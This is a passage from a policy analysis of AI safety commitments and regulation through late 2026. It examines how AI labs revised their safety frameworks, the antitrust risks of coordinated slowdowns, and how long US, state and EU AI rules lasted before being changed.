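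By the end of the year the offers were somewhat more concrete. On 30 November, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text. Four days later, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate. He also warned that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and would be easy to game.

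Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are also discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed one in July, modelled on the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. Duball's headline, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, fairly describes how the White House accord of September is enforced. But *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies that signed it have since set dates to hire outside auditors, by 31 December 2026, and to adopt control standards and hold board reviews, in January. Outsiders will therefore soon know whether the companies have met these deadlines.

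An agreement between competitors also carries a legal risk. On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had in effect formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). American law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, but a company may slow down on its own. The subscribers therefore have to show that there was an agreement, which is harder than showing that several executives made similar speeches.

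The suit matters for promises because those with the least legal risk are also the weakest. A company that announces its own pause can end it whenever it likes. If competitors signed a contract to pause together, with penalties for breaking it, the promise would be much more credible, but the legal risk would be much greater. Antitrust law similarly restricted penalties in the chemical industry's code. Amodei had asked the American government for a narrow exemption to allow safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

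### Learning or erosion

The two big revisions, OpenAI's and Anthropic's, do badly on direction, one of the five tests for telling learning from erosion. OpenAI weakened, removed or moved 30 commitments and strengthened 2, while Anthropic weakened, removed or moved 56 and strengthened 4. Some imbalance is natural because both companies had written strict policies when little was known, but if most of the changes had come from honest learning, more of the old commitments should have turned out too weak. Google DeepMind's latest revision and Meta's do much better, as each strengthened more commitments than it loosened.

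OpenAI set rules in advance for any future adjustment, including a check on the danger itself. But the trigger is a rival's release, which bears on the competitive disadvantage of keeping a promise. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI's leaders can also overrule its internal safety advisory group, so the people who gain from a change can decide whether to make it. OpenAI published a list of 12 changes, from which a reader could identify only 18 of the 42 material changes.

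OpenAI's training pauses are better evidence of learning than its rewritten framework. It stopped training after a break-in and again after a containment failure, and changed its security before resuming. Planned adaptation should work this way, with an accident setting off a review. But OpenAI did not revise a published promise in either case.

This record gives little support to the view that short horizons lead firms to break promises. Anthropic and OpenAI were run by founders and not publicly traded when they made these revisions. Together they loosened 133 existing commitments and strengthened 16, so 89% of their changes loosened commitments. The figure was 56% for Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, whose parent companies report to shareholders every quarter. Pressure from impatient shareholders should have produced the opposite pattern. However, Anthropic and OpenAI had more to loosen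 because they had written strict commitments in 2023, before most of the others had written any.

The enforcement view fits better. Nobody could penalise the companies for changing their policies, and the two that loosened theirs most cited their rivals in the new versions. Those reasons may not be the real ones, because a company that simply wanted to release models sooner would also blame its rivals, competition being a more sympathetic excuse than impatience. The slowdowns count somewhat against the enforcement view, because companies accepted delays that nobody imposed on them. But the slowdowns were short, and brief slowdowns by a leader fit Fudenberg and Koh's racing model.

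Meta's 57 new commitments could be evidence that companies improve their promises as they learn, or that they respond to the prospect of enforcement. The Future of Life Institute notes that companies were publishing fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached.

### Why the same few companies cannot settle it

In the keep-or-break model, a short horizon or competition can lead a company to break a promise, so outsiders struggle to tell which was the cause. Suppose two companies could each save 5 by breaking a promise that earns them trust worth 1 a year. One has no rivals, but its chief executive has a 20% chance of leaving each year and would keep the promise only if breaking it saved 3.2 or less. The other's chief executive has a 5% chance of leaving each year, but breaking the promise would raise the company's chance of a lasting lead, worth 20 a year,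 by 2.5 percentage points. That chief executive would keep the promise only if breaking it saved 4.6 or less, so both companies break it.

Outsiders cannot compare the leading AI developers with one that has no rivals, because they all face the same technology and one another. Comparing the same companies over time is also difficult because the possible causes changed at the same time. Between 2023 and 2026, models improved faster, competition grew, and the two companies with the strictest early promises moved towards stock-market listings. If promises weakened over those years, any of these changes could be responsible, and a longer record of the same companies would not show which.

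Comparing companies at the same moment controls for the pace of technological change they all face, but it leaves very few cases. Suppose three of the seven developers that revised their frameworks had short planning horizons, and those same three had loosened their promises most. The probability of that match by chance is 1 in 35. The probability of at least two of the three matching by chance is 13 in 35, so only a perfect match would be much evidence of a link. Even then, something else the three companies had in common might explain the result, such as having made the strictest promises to begin with.

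Researchers would learn more by comparing promises within one company. Some commitments delay a release, such as waiting until safeguards are ready, while others only cost money, such as paying for an outside review afterwards. If competition is the main reason companies weaken their commitments, we should expect them to loosen the ones that cause delay and mostly keep the others. If the reason is short planning horizons, we should expect both kinds to weaken whenever their benefits are far off. Zhu has published the text and coding of every commitment, so researchers could try this now, though the coding does not yet separate promises that cause delay from those that only cost money.

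Anthropic's stock-market listing on 19 November 2026 allows another comparison, because it gave the company new shareholders without changing its rivals or its technology. Eleven days later, Anthropic announced the training delay. People who fear stock-market pressure would have expected the opposite, but Anthropic may have planned the delay before it listed. Its next few policy revisions will be more informative, especially when compared with those of OpenAI, which faces the same rivals but has no public shareholders. OpenAI has already filed to list, so this comparison may not be possible for long.

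## How long government rules on AI have lasted

The companies that made promises to the White House in 2023 said they would keep them until regulation covered the same issues. Governments have since written a good deal of regulation and have already changed much of it, sometimes days before companies had to comply.

The table lists eleven laws, orders, institutions and declarations. It dates the EU law from its entry into force and the others from their signing or announcement. A major change is one that ended the rule, postponed its main duties or altered an institution's remit.

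| Instrument | Legal form | Start | First major change | Months until change | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order on AI | US executive order | 30 October 2023 | Revoked 20 January 2025 | 15 | Gone |
| Bletchley Declaration | International declaration | 1 November 2023 | None | 37 so far | Unchanged, with no binding duties |
| US AI Safety Institute | Office in the Commerce Department | 1 November 2023 | Renamed with a new remit, 3 June 2025 | 19 | Operating under an acting director |
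| UK AI Safety Institute | Office in the technology department | 2 November 2023 | Renamed with a new remit, 14 February 2025 | 15 | Operating |
| Colorado AI Act | State statute | 17 May 2024 | Delayed 28 August 2025 | 15 | Replaced before it took effect |
| EU AI Act | EU regulation | 1 August 2024 | Main deadlines moved 27 July 2026 | 24 | Partly in force |
| Rule on AI chip exports | US agency rule | 13 January 2025 | Withdrawal announced 13 May 2025 | 4 | Never enforced |
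| California's SB 53 | State statute | 29 September 2025 | None | 14 so far | In force since January 2026 |
| Trump's order on state AI laws | US executive order | 11 December 2025 | None | Almost 12 so far | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | State statute | 19 December 2025 | None since signing | 11 so far | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | State statute | July 2026 | None | Under 5 so far | Takes effect 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

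Six of the eleven instruments have changed, and the median time until the first change was about 15 months. The three new state laws, in California, New York and Illinois, have not changed, but none is yet as old as Biden's order was when Trump revoked it. The other eight instruments have averaged one major change per 24 months of existence. At that rate, the chance that all three state laws would still be unchanged is more than one in four, so their record so far is weak evidence that they will last.

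The sample is also less varied than it looks, because it leaves out China, South Korea and most American states, and because the arrival of one new president accounts for three of the six changes.

### Orders that ended with a presidency

President Biden's order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government and told dozens of agencies to write guidance. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, and neither president needed a vote in Congress to act.

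Biden's Commerce Department issued its chip export rule a week before he left office. The rule divided countries into three groups with different access to advanced AI chips, and chipmakers had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, the new administration announced that it would withdraw the rule, which Nvidia had publicly opposed.

A computing threshold from Biden's order remains in California law, although the order itself has ended. The state's SB 53 covers developers whose models took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, which matches the threshold in the order, according to *Federal vs. State AI Law Showdown*, an article by the computing infrastructure company Introl. A state legislature could keep the threshold because the president cannot repeal state statutes.

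### Institutes that changed their names

Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes within a day of each other in November 2023. Both institutes still test advanced models, but the two governments have since dropped "safety" from their names.

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, seven months after Labour replaced the Conservatives in government. Ministers said it would concentrate on crime and national security and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The renaming came three days after the American vice president, J.D. Vance, criticised the emphasis on safety at a summit in Paris, where Britain and the United States declined to sign the closing declaration. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to bring in binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, but it had introduced no such bill by the end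 of 2025.

In late May 2025 the US AI Safety Institute was due to become the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, according to Axios (2025). An early draft of the announcement gave it largely the same responsibilities. Five days later the Commerce Department (2025) instead announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which it called "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". In a March 2026 presentation, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, listed five focus areas, including helping American AI spread at home and abroad, tracking competition with China, and protecting American AI from adversaries (NIST, 2026). The area closest to the institute's old remit is supporting the "secure deployment" of American AI.

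The US AI Safety Institute kept testing models after the government renamed it CAISI and changed its purpose. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed in August 2024 to let the institute examine their models before release, and in September 2025 both companies described weaknesses that CAISI and its British counterpart had found in their systems. A press release was enough to change the institute's purpose because Congress had never defined that purpose in law.

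The institute's functions have lasted much longer than its leaders. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director, left in February 2025 after a year and later joined Anthropic. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead it, then replaced him with Chris Fall before Burns had finished onboarding, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). Fall resigned after three months. A Commerce official said his appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios's *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026).

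Arvind Raman, who had become head of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting director. In July the department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but in September ANSI (2026), the American standards organisation, still described Raman as acting director. Companies have little basis for predicting how CAISI will treat them in a year. Turnover among the scientists who run the tests may matter more, but there is less public information about it.

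### A Colorado law that never took effect

Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI in May 2024. It covered systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. Companies that made or used these systems would have had to assess their effects, run risk management programmes and take reasonable care to avoid discrimination.

Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado AI Act with reservations about its "complex compliance regime" and set up a group to revise it. The legislature failed to agree on amendments in its regular 2025 session. Polis then called a special session, where legislators again failed to agree and only moved the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026 (Akin, *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205*, 2025).

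In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's AI law, arguing that it was unconstitutional. The US Justice Department joined the suit about two weeks later, its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, agreed with xAI and the department to suspend the case's deadlines. A judge then barred enforcement until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction (Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*, 2026).

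A statute is harder to change than an executive order only while legislators disagree about changing it. After two years of argument, Colorado's legislature replaced the law in two weeks. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the official record of the new bill, shows that senators introduced it on 1 May and Governor Polis signed it on 14 May. The Senate approved it 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6.

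Colorado's new law starts on 1 January 2027. Companies must tell people when an automated system plays a material part in a decision the law covers, explain an unfavourable result within 30 days, and let people correct false data and ask for a human review. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), from a privacy group that supported the original law, reports that the legislature dropped the duty of care, the risk programmes, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general. Companies also get 60 days to fix most violations before the attorney general can act, a grace period that expires in 2030. The court order also covers the new law, so Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that the start date could slip again.

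### Europe moves its deadlines

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but lawmakers spread its duties over several years. Bans on certain uses of AI began on time in February 2025, as did duties for makers of general-purpose models in August 2025. The largest set of duties, for "high-risk" systems such as those that screen job applicants or score credit, was due on 2 August 2026.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying parts of the EU AI Act. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline for stand-alone systems. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new deadlines as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, a delay of 16 months, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, a delay of 12 months.

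FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, says the deadline was moved so that technical standards, guidelines and national authorities would be in place before enforcement. Companies cannot easily prove that they meet standards before those standards are written. The Commission first proposed tying the deadline to the arrival of the standards, with a latest possible date. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead. Companies can plan around these, but lawmakers may have to move them again if the standards are late.

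The amendment also tightened the Act. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, according to AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendment also gives the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement.

Moving a deadline once makes the next one less credible. Suppose a company can prepare for a rule now for €1 million, or wait and pay €1.3 million in a rush if the rule takes effect. Preparing early makes financial sense only if the company thinks the rule has more than a 77% chance of taking effect. Colorado's law never took effect, so the companies that waited saved money. If enough companies wait, the industry will not be ready when the next deadline approaches, which gives legislators a reason to delay again.

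### Attempts to override the states

The United States has no broad federal statute on AI, so developers there mostly face state laws, which the federal government has repeatedly tried to block. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 (Greenberg Traurig, 2025). That November, Republican leaders looked for another bill to add a similar measure to (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

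On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an order that aims at "global AI dominance" through minimal regulation. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the order doesn't itself override any state law, but tells federal agencies to challenge state AI laws in court, issue guidance, and attach conditions to federal funding. In January the Justice Department set up a task force for the lawsuits so that AI companies could be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation", in the words of a memo quoted in CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*. Six months after the order, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states had kept legislating. Illinois passed its audit law the following month.

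Congress has since considered shorter or more balanced versions. A bipartisan House draft would override state laws for three years instead of ten (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a bill that would override state laws but also impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). That could leave developers under stricter rules than they face now.

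Neither draft had become law by early December. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterm elections, so from January any override will need either support from both parties or a president willing to accept the Democrats' version.

### What the president said in autumn 2026

On 14 September Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). Within three weeks he had met the leaders of the largest AI companies and announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). The task force was to consult consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

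In early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

President Trump's position moved back and forth over about nine weeks, even though the government had not changed. His December 2025 order against state AI laws stayed in force throughout. An executive order is the easiest of these rules to undo, but it is still a better guide to next year's policy than a president's latest remark.

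### Which forms lasted

Executive orders and agency rules issued late in an administration lasted the shortest time because a successor can cancel them without legislation. The institutes lasted longer by changing their purpose. Statutes also remained law for longer, but Colorado's lasted 24 months without ever taking effect.

The Bletchley Declaration has lasted the longest without changes. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed it in November 2023, agreeing that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm and that the signatories should work together on the risks. It has not needed changes because it does not require them to do anything specific. The Paris Call of November 2026 has the same weakness. It sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

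Oversight of AI may last longer when older agencies apply existing law. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI by early 2025, most of them in radiology. A device maker can ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes along with the device, then update the software within that plan without a new application. The binding rule therefore allows for planned adaptation. Rost rates the FDA's accountability as strong because it can demand evidence, recall a device and withdraw its approval. But the FDA had authorised no devices based on generative AI, and Rost's ratings are one person's judgement of how well a system works. They do not measure how long it will last.

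### Why the rules changed

A change of government explains the American federal cases well. Trump's administration ended Biden's order and the chip rule and renamed the institute within five months. This fits the turnover version of the short-horizon view, although the new officials had different goals and probably planned at least as far ahead as the old ones.

Political turnover explains very little of the change in Colorado's law. Polis was governor throughout, and Senator Robert Rodriguez sponsored the original law, the delay and the replacement. In Europe, voters elected a new Parliament in June 2024, but Ursula von der Leyen led both the Commission that proposed the AI Act in 2021 and the one that proposed the delay.

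Pressure from industry fits those two cases better. Davis Wright Tremaine cites extensive industry opposition and xAI's lawsuit as reasons for the change in Colorado, but the lawsuit came after the first delay, and the governor had doubts about the law from the start. Competition with China is explicit in federal policy, in CAISI's focus areas and in Trump's condition for accepting guardrails, but it can hardly explain why Colorado dropped its duties for companies that screen job applicants.

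AI advanced a great deal in these three years, but there is little evidence that this caused the rules to change. The best example of technology driving a change is Europe's new ban on intimate images, which followed a scandal in early 2026 over pictures that people had made with xAI's chatbot, Grok. Europe's standards were late because of administrative failures. Colorado's legislature replaced its law because of the burden on companies, which Polis had complained about on the day he signed the original.

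Timing is the strongest evidence for the enforcement view. The Commerce Department dropped the chip rule two days before companies had to comply, the EU moved its deadlines with six days left, and Colorado replaced its law less than seven weeks before it was due to take effect. Repeated loosening just before a promise required a sacrifice would count against the idea that governments were learning. But legislatures tend to act at the last minute whatever their reasons, so the pattern is only suggestive.

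California's SB 53 took effect unchanged. It mostly requires developers to publish documents that several of them already published, and Anthropic had endorsed it. New York legislators passed a stronger bill, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of severe harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on condition that they align it with California's law, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the maximum fine for a first violation as $1 million.

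Illinois will be a better test of whether cost and approaching deadlines drive these changes. Its law is the first to make large developers pay for independent audits every year, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). If they do, the pressure to delay the audits should peak in late 2027.

### What a developer must do when it revises its framework

SB 53's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including materially false statements about following the framework.

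The law makes it illegal for a developer to break its framework but lets the developer rewrite it, with no minimum level of safety for the new version. The developer must justify its changes but does not have to list them, and Zhu's comparison of company frameworks found that explanations often leave out what a company has loosened. The $1 million fine is also small. Anthropic took in about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $1 million roughly every eight minutes.

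A developer can also choose which of its documents the law covers. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for California and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Two months later it removed the voluntary policy's promise to pause. California's SB 53 was already in force, but the change may not have triggered any duty under it.

The European rules are stricter on paper. The EU AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them one way to show compliance. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, while Meta refused. A signatory must reassess its safety framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate. Each update needs a version number, a date and a changelog describing how and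 why the framework changed, and the company must send the AI Office the unredacted text within five business days. The framework must also remain at least "state-of-the-art", which gives the office grounds to object if a company lowers its standards.

The public sees less of this than in California, because signatories need to publish only a summary, and only where that helps reduce the risks. The penalties are far larger, at up to 3% of a company's worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with yearly revenue of $68 billion could be fined about $2 billion. The Act lets the Commission impose these fines only from August 2026, so nobody yet knows how willingly it will use them.

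### Could a later government undo this?

California's legislature can repeal SB 53 by majority vote if the governor agrees, and Gavin Newsom, who signed it, leaves office in January 2027. The law includes a form of planned adaptation. A state department must recommend each year whether to update its definitions, such as the computing threshold, but legislators can ignore the recommendations.

Congress could also override the law, or a court could find it unconstitutional. An executive order can't override it, and LAist's *Trump seeks to preempt state AI laws via an executive order* reports doubts about the legality of the December order. Colorado's experience suggests that a lawsuit can affect a law before a court decides the case, since the state's own attorney general agreed to a pause.

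Weakening the European duties would normally take a Commission proposal, a majority in the Parliament, and the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states with 65% of the population. The 2026 amendment completed this process in under eight months. The code of practice is easier to change because it is not legislation. The Commission could also leave the duties in place and decline to enforce them. If it did, the European rules would still appear to have lasted in a count of amendments and repeals.
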